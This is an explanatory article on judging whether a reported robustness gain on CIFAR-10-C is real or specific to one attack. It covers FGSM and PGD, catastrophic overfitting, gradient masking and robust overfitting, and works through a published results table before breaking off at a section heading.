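# Testing whether a robustness gain on CIFAR-10-C is real or specific to one attack

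## What CIFAR-10-C, FGSM and PGD measure

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct when the picture changes in ways that leave the subject recognisable. Common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, are changes that happen by accident. Adversarial perturbations are small changes computed to make a particular classifier fail. CIFAR-10-C is a standard test set for corruptions, while FGSM and PGD are standard methods for computing perturbations. Some researchers who propose a new training method attack the corrupted images with FGSM or PGD and report that their method raises accuracy. The classifier may then have become harder to fool in general, or only harder to fool with that attack.

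### The construction of CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, according to the catalogue entry for TensorFlow's *cifar10_corrupted*, which makes 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, designed fifteen corruptions for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and released CIFAR-10-C as a smaller edition. The fifteen fall into four groups:

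- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five severities, so the main set holds 15 × 5 × 10,000 = 750,000 images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for validation, so that researchers could tune a method without using the fifteen test corruptions. Counting all nineteen gives 950,000 images, the figure in the documentation of rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C*. An average over nineteen corruptions is not comparable with an average over fifteen, and authors do not always say which they used. According to the official download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in each file have severity 1 and the last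 10,000 have severity 5, so an evaluator who loads only the first 10,000 tests each corruption only at its mildest.

The benchmark measures an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and c a corruption drawn from the set. Nobody picks the corruption to suit the classifier. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case over small perturbations tailored to the classifier, and they discourage training on the test corruptions, since the score should reflect performance on changes the network has not met. Corruption accuracy is also a plain count over fixed files, so two evaluators with the same deterministic model and the same files should get the same number. Attacked accuracy is different, because it depends on how well somebody ran the attack.

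### Perturbation limits and their units

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, which for CIFAR-10 means adding a list of 3,072 numbers to the image's values. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The perturbation limit ε is the maximum allowed value of the norm the evaluator chooses.

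The choice of norm changes the problem substantially. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 meets the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can change a single value by half the available range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

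The units of ε are easy to confuse. With pixel values from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A limit of ε = 0.01 is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255, while ε = 0.03 is about 7.7/255, slightly under it. Preprocessing can also change the scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, but preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that 0.1 is not 0.1 of the pixel range.

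### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Both attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly. An attacker who knows the model can compute this gradient as easily as the person who trained it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step:

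x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ).

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel value change by up to ε independently of the others. If the loss were linear in the image, the most damaging change would move each value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Small changes to every pixel value can add up to a wrong answer, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose the model computes a score w·x and answers correctly when the score is positive. Moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the mean absolute weight. With n = 3,072, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the score falls by about 1.5 (ignoring pixels already at the end of their range). An image that scored 1.0 now scores about −0.5 and is misclassified, although no pixel value has moved by more than three steps out of 255.

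If the same ±0.01 changes have random signs, their expected effect on the score is zero. If all the weights have magnitude 0.05, the typical effect is ε·m·√n, or about 0.03, some 55 times smaller than the effect of FGSM. Good performance on noisy images is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25. A standard network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and a network trained with random ±ε noise still misclassified 86.2%. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%, but that was measured with the same attack used in training, so it doesn't show how the network would perform against a stronger one.

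Deep networks are not linear, so the example is only limited evidence about them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the success of FGSM to networks behaving almost linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption by counting the linear pieces of the network's function along a line from the image. The FGSM direction crosses significantly more pieces than a random direction does. The gradient at the image may therefore predict the loss at distance ε poorly, and a single large step can miss an error that is closer to the image or in a different direction.

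Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips each value to within ε of the original, then to the range from 0 to 1. The attack may start at the original image or at a random point within the limit, and an evaluator may restart it many times. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*).

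Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which is now the usual statement of adversarial training:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation chooses parameters that keep that loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer uses an attack to approximate the maximum. Most of the problems in this subject arise because training with FGSM teaches the model to have low loss at one point per image, the one FGSM finds, while the formula requires low loss everywhere within the limit.

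To test how well PGD finds the worst-case perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This is good evidence for the networks they examined, which were trained either normally or adversarially with PGD, but it may not apply to new methods that need evaluating if they change the loss surface in some other way.

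### Four accuracies

An evaluator with clean images, corrupted images and an attack can measure four things: clean accuracy, corruption accuracy, attacked accuracy on clean images, and attacked accuracy on corrupted images. In the last case, the attacker starts from the stored corrupted image, and ε limits the distance from that image. The clean original may be much further away, because common corruptions lie at a very high ℓp distance from clean samples, as Kireev and colleagues observe.

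*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports all four for a large collection of models, under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Its "shifted" images give half the weight to the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions and half to four other test sets with the same classes. Two of its rows follow, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Clean, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked ℓ∞ adversarially trained network | 93.25 | 76.04 | 70.76 | 44.49 |
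| Network that Kireev and colleagues trained for corruptions | 94.75 | 80.39 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The second network scores higher on both unattacked columns but has practically no resistance to the attack. Reading its 80.39 as "robustness" in the security sense would overstate that robustness by about eighty points.

Clean accuracy is also a poor predictor of the fourth number, attacked accuracy on shifted images. Across the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues analysed, a straight-line fit between the two had an R² of only 0.12. Attacked accuracy on clean images was a much better predictor, with an R² of 0.99. But one network lost 46 points of attacked accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, so a good attacked accuracy on clean images cannot replace the measurement on corrupted ones.

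Authors report these numbers in several confusing ways. *AROID* (2023), a paper on data augmentation by Lin Li, Jianing Qiu and Michael Spratling, uses "clean accuracy" for accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images without an attack, though it reports that number separately from accuracy under attack on the same images. Omitting the number does more harm. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026), by Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, gives FGSM and PGD accuracies for twelve corruptions at three limits, but no accuracy on those corrupted images without an attack.

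A gain in accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on the same images before the attack. An image that the model already misclassifies also counts as wrong under attack, so a model that recognises more corrupted images can score higher under attack without resisting it any better. Suppose a method raises accuracy on corrupted images from 70% to 85%, and PGD accuracy on the same images from 50% to 61%. Among the images each model classified correctly before the attack, the share still correct under attack rises only from about 71% to about 72%, so nearly all of the 11-point gain comes from recognising more corrupted images in the first place.

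Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same problem when comparing performance on clean and corrupted ImageNet images. On a scale that sets AlexNet, a 2012 network, at 100, the later ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7. When they measured only the additional error that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Most of the apparent progress in corruption robustness therefore came from better accuracy on clean images.

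### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. The attacker may use a different perturbation δ for each image. One perturbation that causes a misclassification is enough to show that an image is not robust, but a failed attack does not show that the image is robust, because another allowed perturbation may still cause an error. The attacked accuracy therefore equals the robust accuracy plus the share of non-robust images on which the attack failed, so it can never be lower than the robust accuracy.

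Computing exact robust accuracy under ℓp limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction for certain images. This bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not designed for certification. Most published evaluations therefore use attacks, which give an upper bound, and better attacks make that bound tighter. A badly chosen step size or too few steps makes a model look more robust than it is.

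Attacked accuracy can overestimate robust accuracy more for one model than for another, which distorts comparisons between methods much more than a uniform overestimate would. Suppose a baseline has an attacked accuracy of 45% and a robust accuracy of 44%, while a new method has 60% and 30%. The published table would show a gain of 15 points, although robust accuracy fell by 14. Because each attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real difference. Even if PGD works well against the baseline, the reported gain may be false because PGD may miss many errors on the new model.

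### False gains and narrow gains

A reported gain can mislead in two ways, which need different tests. The first is a *false* gain, which a better attack with the same norm and the same ε removes. The original attack missed existing errors, so the model was never more robust in the sense claimed. Gradient masking can cause this by making the gradients useless to an attacker while errors remain nearby. Another possible cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on FGSM images keeps a high FGSM accuracy but fails against PGD.

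A gain is true but *narrow* if it survives stronger attacks of the same kind but holds only for the perturbation used in training. Training on Gaussian noise can produce a narrow gain without any attacker. Kireev and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy on the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C but reduced it on the digital and weather ones. A network trained only on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05 even had its lowest loss near that noise level, and a higher loss on images with less or more noise. Using clean images for half of each training batch raised corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. The improvement on noise was real, but a single average over corruptions would have hidden which corruptions it did not extend to.

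Adversarial training can also improve robustness to one kind of perturbation but not another. Kireev and colleagues found that training with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 raised corruption accuracy from 74.5% to 82.7%. Training at 8/255, the usual limit in security work, gave 73.8%, so any protection it gave against ℓ∞ attacks did not extend to corruptions on average.

An evaluator can expose a false gain by keeping the perturbation limit fixed and improving the attack, and a narrow gain by changing the perturbation, such as by using another norm, a larger limit or a corruption absent from training. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other, and a method that fails the first can still be useful. One example is adversarial logit pairing, a defence for large image classifiers. Other researchers had already broken it when Hendrycks and Dietterich tried it on sequences of images that change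 slightly from frame to frame with no attacker involved. It still improved stability on these sequences, where a network fine-tuned with it changed its answer between frames 41% less often.

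## How training can defeat one attack without making the model robust

One dimension is enough to show how an attack can miss errors that lie within its perturbation limit. Call the model's score for the correct class, minus its highest score for any other class, the *margin*. The model is wrong when the margin is negative. Starting from an image, move in the direction FGSM chooses and let t be the fraction of ε travelled so far. Suppose the margin along this line is

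m(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t).

At the original image (t = 0), the margin is 1 and its slope is −6, so FGSM steps in a direction that initially lowers the margin. If the margin kept falling at that rate, a full step would bring it to −5. Instead, it falls to a minimum of −0.5 at t = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at t = 1. The attack fails and the evaluator counts the image as correct, even though the model is wrong at every point from about t = 0.21 to t = 0.79. PGD with a step size of ε/4 finds an error on its first step, where the margin is −0.125.

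FGSM with half the limit would also have succeeded here, which suggests comparing accuracy at different values of the limit, ε. Every perturbation within a small limit is also within a larger one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If accuracy under an attack does rise, the attack must be missing errors at the larger limit.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM images allows this kind of curve because it computes the loss only at t = 1. The loss is the same whether the margin stays at 1 along the whole path or falls below zero and returns to 1 by the end.

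*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss surface changes during training. Early on, it is close to linear around each image, so FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation, and accuracy is about the same under FGSM and PGD. A few updates before accuracy under PGD collapses, the decision boundary (the surface where the model's answer changes) begins to wrap around the original image and its FGSM copy. At first the model still classifies the region between them correctly. The bend then deepens until the model misclassifies that region, and PGD finds adversarial examples there.

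In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a standard image network, PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under FGSM suddenly jumped on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. Their plain FGSM run ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD, so the failure could not be detected from clean accuracy.

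Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed FGSM-trained network and a PGD-trained network at several limits. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 | 41.18 |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
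| PGD | FGSM | 70.87 | 64.14 | 50.86 | 40.66 | 31.47 |
| PGD | PGD | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |

Accuracy in the first row more than doubles between 3/255 and 5/255, but robust accuracy cannot rise as the allowed perturbation grows. At 9/255, an evaluator who used only FGSM would score the collapsed network seven points higher than the PGD-trained one. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern *epsilon overfitting* because the model does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others in the same direction.

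Two other experiments point to the same dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli drew slices through the decision boundary and found that a new boundary had formed along the FGSM direction, so that small steps fooled the model where full steps did not. Wong and colleagues found that PGD changed most pixels by close to the full ±ε on a successfully trained network, but changed more of them by intermediate amounts on a collapsed network. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the collapsed network had rarely been trained on these intermediate values.

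Further FGSM training rarely repairs the damage. FGSM no longer finds the images that the model misclassifies, and the image it produces sometimes has a lower loss than the original, so training on it does not push the model to correct those errors. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on such images distorts the loss surface further.

A single-step attack can also stop working without a dip. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the input about that far. This training collapsed too, but because the perturbations DeepFool produced had become too short. No new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and large perturbations remained more effective than small ones. Attacking at several perturbation limits would expose the FGSM failure but might not expose this one.

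### Local linearity and GradAlign

Since FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, a common account of catastrophic overfitting blames curvature, and in 2020 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion built a remedy on it, GradAlign. It measures whether the gradient keeps its direction when the image moves a little:

GradAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ),

where η is random noise of up to ε per pixel value. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, as they would for a linear loss. The trainer adds λ(1 − GradAlign) to the loss, with λ = 0.2 as the recommended weight for CIFAR-10, which penalises a gradient that turns. The penalty needs extra gradient computations, so it gives back part of the time that single-step training saves.

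Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a measure that takes less compute because it compares two gradients that training already computes, one before the attack's step and one after it. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the margin is −6 at t = 0 and +6 at t = 1, so the gradient reverses and the cosine between the two gradients is −1. In a real FGSM training run, PertAlign and GradAlign both began to fall at about batch 3775, while accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD did not visibly separate until about batch 3825.

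The same two gradients can also suggest a better step size. If g is the gradient at the start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α, then a quadratic approximation puts the highest loss at

α* = α / ( 1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁ ),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. In the example, take the loss to be the negative of the margin. With a full step (α = 1), g = 6 and g′ = −6, the formula gives α* = 1/2, the bottom of the dip. SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues build on this formula, carries the estimate over from one batch to the next, caps it at 2ε, and gives each pixel value a random step between zero and the result.

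The gradients turn before accuracy collapses, which fits the curvature account but does not prove it, since a third factor could cause both. Interventions are better evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* that plain FGSM training at 8/255 ended at 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while adding GradAlign gave 47.6%. They also saw the length of the input gradient jump about sixfold at epoch 11, when accuracy collapsed, and found that penalising that length also prevented the collapse.

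But other changes with no obvious connection to curvature worked about as well. Moving the first layer's filter two pixels at a time instead of one gave 47.2%. Blanking out a random 30% of the pixels before computing the attack gave 48.5%, though blanking out 20% or less still ended at zero. Perhaps these changes limit curvature indirectly. GradAlign also fails on some data. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue, Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ, and the best reached only 8.65% under PGD. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli wrote in 2021 that the cause remained unclear, and Teymourian and colleagues still regard the explanation as incomplete. A modest change to the architecture or the data can determine whether FGSM training collapses, so a method that only prevents the collapse can show a gain of more than 40 points over a baseline that collapsed.

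### Step size, random start and training length

Researchers use single-step training because it is fast. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, it took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training. They varied the starting point and step size of the training attack at ε = 8/255, then tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
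|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random point within the limit | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random point within the limit | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random point within the limit | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The failure at 16/255 can be explained geometrically. A step of 2ε reaches the limit from any starting point inside it, so after clipping, every pixel value has changed by exactly ε, as in plain FGSM. A step of ε from a uniformly random start changes pixel values by 0.75ε on average, with half of them changing by between zero and ε. At 1.25ε, the best setting in the table, the average change is about 0.86ε.

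Wong and colleagues concluded that training perturbations need to cover the whole allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller. Later results suggest that size is not the full explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the result to the limit, which makes the perturbations larger. PGD accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest ε at which training still worked rose from 8/255 to 11/255. Fresh randomness does not seem essential either, because Li, Liu and colleagues gave each image one fixed noise pattern throughout training and still reached 45.2%. Both results fit better with Teymourian and colleagues' suggestion that varying the size of the changes helps because it makes it harder for the model to fit one perturbation size.

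A training recipe that works in a short run can still fail in a longer one. The FGSM runs in the table lasted 30 epochs. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained until convergence with a different learning-rate schedule. The recommended step size of 10/255 eventually led to collapse, and they had to reduce it to 7/255. Evaluating an early checkpoint therefore does not show whether the final network is robust.

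Wong and colleagues catch the problem during training with a check that takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, they run five-step PGD on a single batch of training images and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping the plain FGSM run in time left a network with 38.86% PGD accuracy instead of zero, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because it had not finished learning.

### Overconfident outputs and label leaking

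Overconfidence, like catastrophic overfitting, is a form of gradient masking, and it can occur in a model that has never trained on attacked images. With two classes, the usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). The slope is about −0.27 at a margin of 1 and about −2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20. A small slope alone does not weaken FGSM or PGD, because they use only the sign of the gradient. At a margin of 200, however, the slope is about −10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so the attack stays at its starting point.

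Multiplying all of a model's scores by 200 would make the computed gradient zero on an image with a margin of 1. The model would still give the same answer to every image, so its robust accuracy could not change, but its measured accuracy under PGD might rise almost to its clean accuracy. More PGD steps would not help while the gradient stayed at zero. Defensive distillation, which Wong and colleagues list among the defences broken by stronger attacks, had this weakness because its training made networks' scores very large. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it in 2016 with attacks that avoided the vanishing gradient. Random or non-differentiable components can also hide gradients.

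*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, 2017) describes a different mechanism, called *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about the label. If the perturbations for cats tended to brighten one group of pixels and those for dogs to darken it, a model could learn to recognise the class from the perturbation instead of the animal. Single-step perturbations are the easiest to learn in this way because a simple rule generates them from the image and the label, and they change almost every pixel by the same amount.

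Higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones is a sign that the perturbations reveal the correct labels. A worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The usual precaution is to compute the perturbation from the model's own prediction instead of the true label. The perturbation stays the same for images the model already classifies correctly. For the others, it is based on a wrong label, so it cannot reveal the correct one.

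Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may overlap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided each training batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the perturbation limit to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they did this to the images the model was most confident about. It was more likely to collapse when they did it to the images the model was least confident about, most of which it misclassified. They interpret this to mean that the model cannot recognise these images by their content, so it relies on patterns in the perturbation instead.

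### Recent results

Since the early studies of 2020 and 2021, researchers have proposed many single-step methods meant to avoid the collapse. Several still fail when the limit grows. The next table is from *SORA*, in which Teymourian and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at four limits. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, in per cent. ATAS adapts the step size to each image. MultiGrad changes a pixel only if several random starts give the same direction for it. N-FGSM uses stronger starting noise and does not clip the result to the limit.

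| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, ATAS keeps 84% clean accuracy but only about 9% accuracy under PGD, and MultiGrad's accuracy under PGD falls to zero. MultiGrad's clean accuracy is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255, although a larger limit normally lowers clean accuracy, as it does for N-FGSM and SORA. The ATAS results at the two larger limits varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.60 and 6.29 points, so a single run could have given a much better or worse result.

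A training method that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on another dataset. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM had 74.86% clean accuracy and 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. SORA had 84.88% and 35.54%, respectively. This comparison comes from SORA's own developers, and SORA is also sensitive to its settings. Changing one constant in its step-size rule from 0.02 to 0.05 raised its clean accuracy on PathMNIST from 84.69% to 90.42% but cut its PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%.

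A method can also favour one attack without collapsing. Zhao and colleagues propose a single-step method that gives low-confidence images a smaller limit and adjusts their training labels. They compare it with an earlier method, FGSM-PGK, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

| Method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGK | 56.14 | 55.36 | 50.90 | 48.94 |
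| Zhao and colleagues | 60.44 | 59.33 | 49.86 | 48.08 |

The new method leads FGSM-PGK by 4.3 points under ten-step PGD but trails it by 0.9 under AutoAttack. Running PGD for 50 steps barely narrows the lead, so the discrepancy is not simply due to too few steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD pushes an image away from the correct class, while C&W targets the easiest wrong class, and that sharper class boundaries help against PGD but can make the network more vulnerable to C&W. Their experiments partly support this. Strengthening the part of the method that suppresses the most likely wrong class raised PGD accuracy from 58.77% to 60.10% but lowered C&W accuracy from 51.02% to 50.75%. The network still classifies 48% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but its lead over FGSM-PGK is specific to PGD and similar attacks.

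A lead under PGD can also persist under AutoAttack. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) reports 57.46% under ten-step PGD, 1.38 points above FGSM-PGK, and its method also stays ahead under AutoAttack when the limit is raised. A reader could not have told the two cases apart from the PGD results alone, because the lead that vanished was the larger one.

### Small perturbation limits

There is good evidence that FGSM training works when ε is small. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε from 1/255 to 16/255, and that plain FGSM training collapsed only above 6/255, or above 9/255 with a random start. On ImageNet at 2/255, Wong and colleagues obtained 43.43% accuracy under PGD with random-start FGSM training, against 43.28% with "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times and updates the perturbation and the model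 together.

Their most convincing result comes from formal verification rather than an attack. They trained two small networks on handwritten digits, one with random-start FGSM and one with PGD, and computed each network's exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% for FGSM and 96.7% for PGD. No stronger attack at that ε can lower these figures, although handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images.

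The one-dimensional example suggests why small limits are safer. If the margin follows a parabola along a line of length ε and equals 1 at both ends, it falls below zero in the middle only when its second derivative exceeds 8/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the required curvature, and reducing ε from 8/255 to 2/255 multiplies it by sixteen. Real loss surfaces are not parabolas, but a smaller limit still leaves less room for a dip.

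A test at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6/255, is well below the range where plain FGSM training collapsed, while ε = 0.03, or about 7.7/255, is above the 6/255 threshold. These thresholds vary with the training run and the dataset. Rice and colleagues saw random-start training collapse at 8/255 in a long run, and several methods that survive 8/255 on CIFAR-10 fail at the same limit on PathMNIST. A small limit also doesn't prevent overconfident outputs, which can stop a gradient attack at any ε.

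### Robust overfitting

Accuracy under attack can also fall during training because the model fits its training images too closely. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with the same attack throughout. Test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

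Accuracy under attack on the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a stronger attack succeeds on the training images as well as the test images. In robust overfitting, the model keeps improving against the attack on its training images, and its robustness declines only on the test images. FGSM training can lead to robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. With the reduced step of 7/255, test accuracy under PGD fell from 46.3% to 40.2% with no sudden collapse.

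Robust overfitting can distort a comparison by several points, even though it does not make an attack fail. TRADES, a training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported PGD accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers took as a clear advance on ordinary PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it with ordinary PGD training by keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last. They chose that checkpoint by its score on the test images, which slightly inflates the result. Choosing by PGD accuracy is also a problem when a method may be fitting PGD itself, because it favours the checkpoint on which PGD misses the most errors.

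## What a published results table already shows: a worked example

A reader can find some of these failures in a published table, without the model. *Explainability-Guided Defense* is a good paper to practise on because Wang and colleagues report accuracy under FGSM and PGD side by side, at three perturbation limits, for each corruption separately. The most informative results would not be visible in the averages alone.

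### The method and its headline result

Wang and colleagues start from a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and look for features it should not rely on. They use LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which hides different parts of an image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model whose coefficients estimate how much each part matters. They flag a feature as spurious if it has a large coefficient that a reference network, ResNet-50, does not support, if its coefficient varies widely between samples, or if the output is very sensitive to it.

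They then retrain the network with three changes. They set the flagged features to zero, penalise the network's sensitivity to them, and add training images attacked with FGSM. The full loss is

L = L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg,

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss, L_adv is the loss on the FGSM images, L_reg is the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the flagged features, and α and λ are weights. After retraining, they run LIME again and repeat the cycle. The table compares this "refined" network with an undefended baseline, giving mean accuracy over twelve corruptions in per cent.

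| Attack | Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Baseline | 70.30 | 37.27 | 22.21 |
| FGSM | Refined | 87.15 | 84.78 | 82.45 |
| PGD | Baseline | 50.47 | 8.76 | 1.79 |
| PGD | Refined | 84.81 | 77.89 | 60.44 |

At ε = 0.01, refinement raises mean accuracy from 70.30% to 87.15% under FGSM, and from 50.47% to 84.81% under PGD.

### The same attack in training and testing

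Wang and colleagues both train and test with FGSM. A good result in the FGSM rows could therefore mean that the network resists perturbation in general or only that it has learned to counter FGSM, so the PGD rows are better evidence.

Most of the gain remains under PGD. At ε = 0.03 it is 60.2 points under FGSM and 58.7 under PGD, and at the two smaller values of ε it is larger under PGD than under FGSM. On eleven of the twelve corruptions, the refined network keeps at least 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, while the baseline never exceeds 5%. A network with catastrophic overfitting would score near zero against a competent PGD attack.

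This is still limited reassurance, because gradient masking could make both attacks miss errors.

### Accuracy as the limit grows

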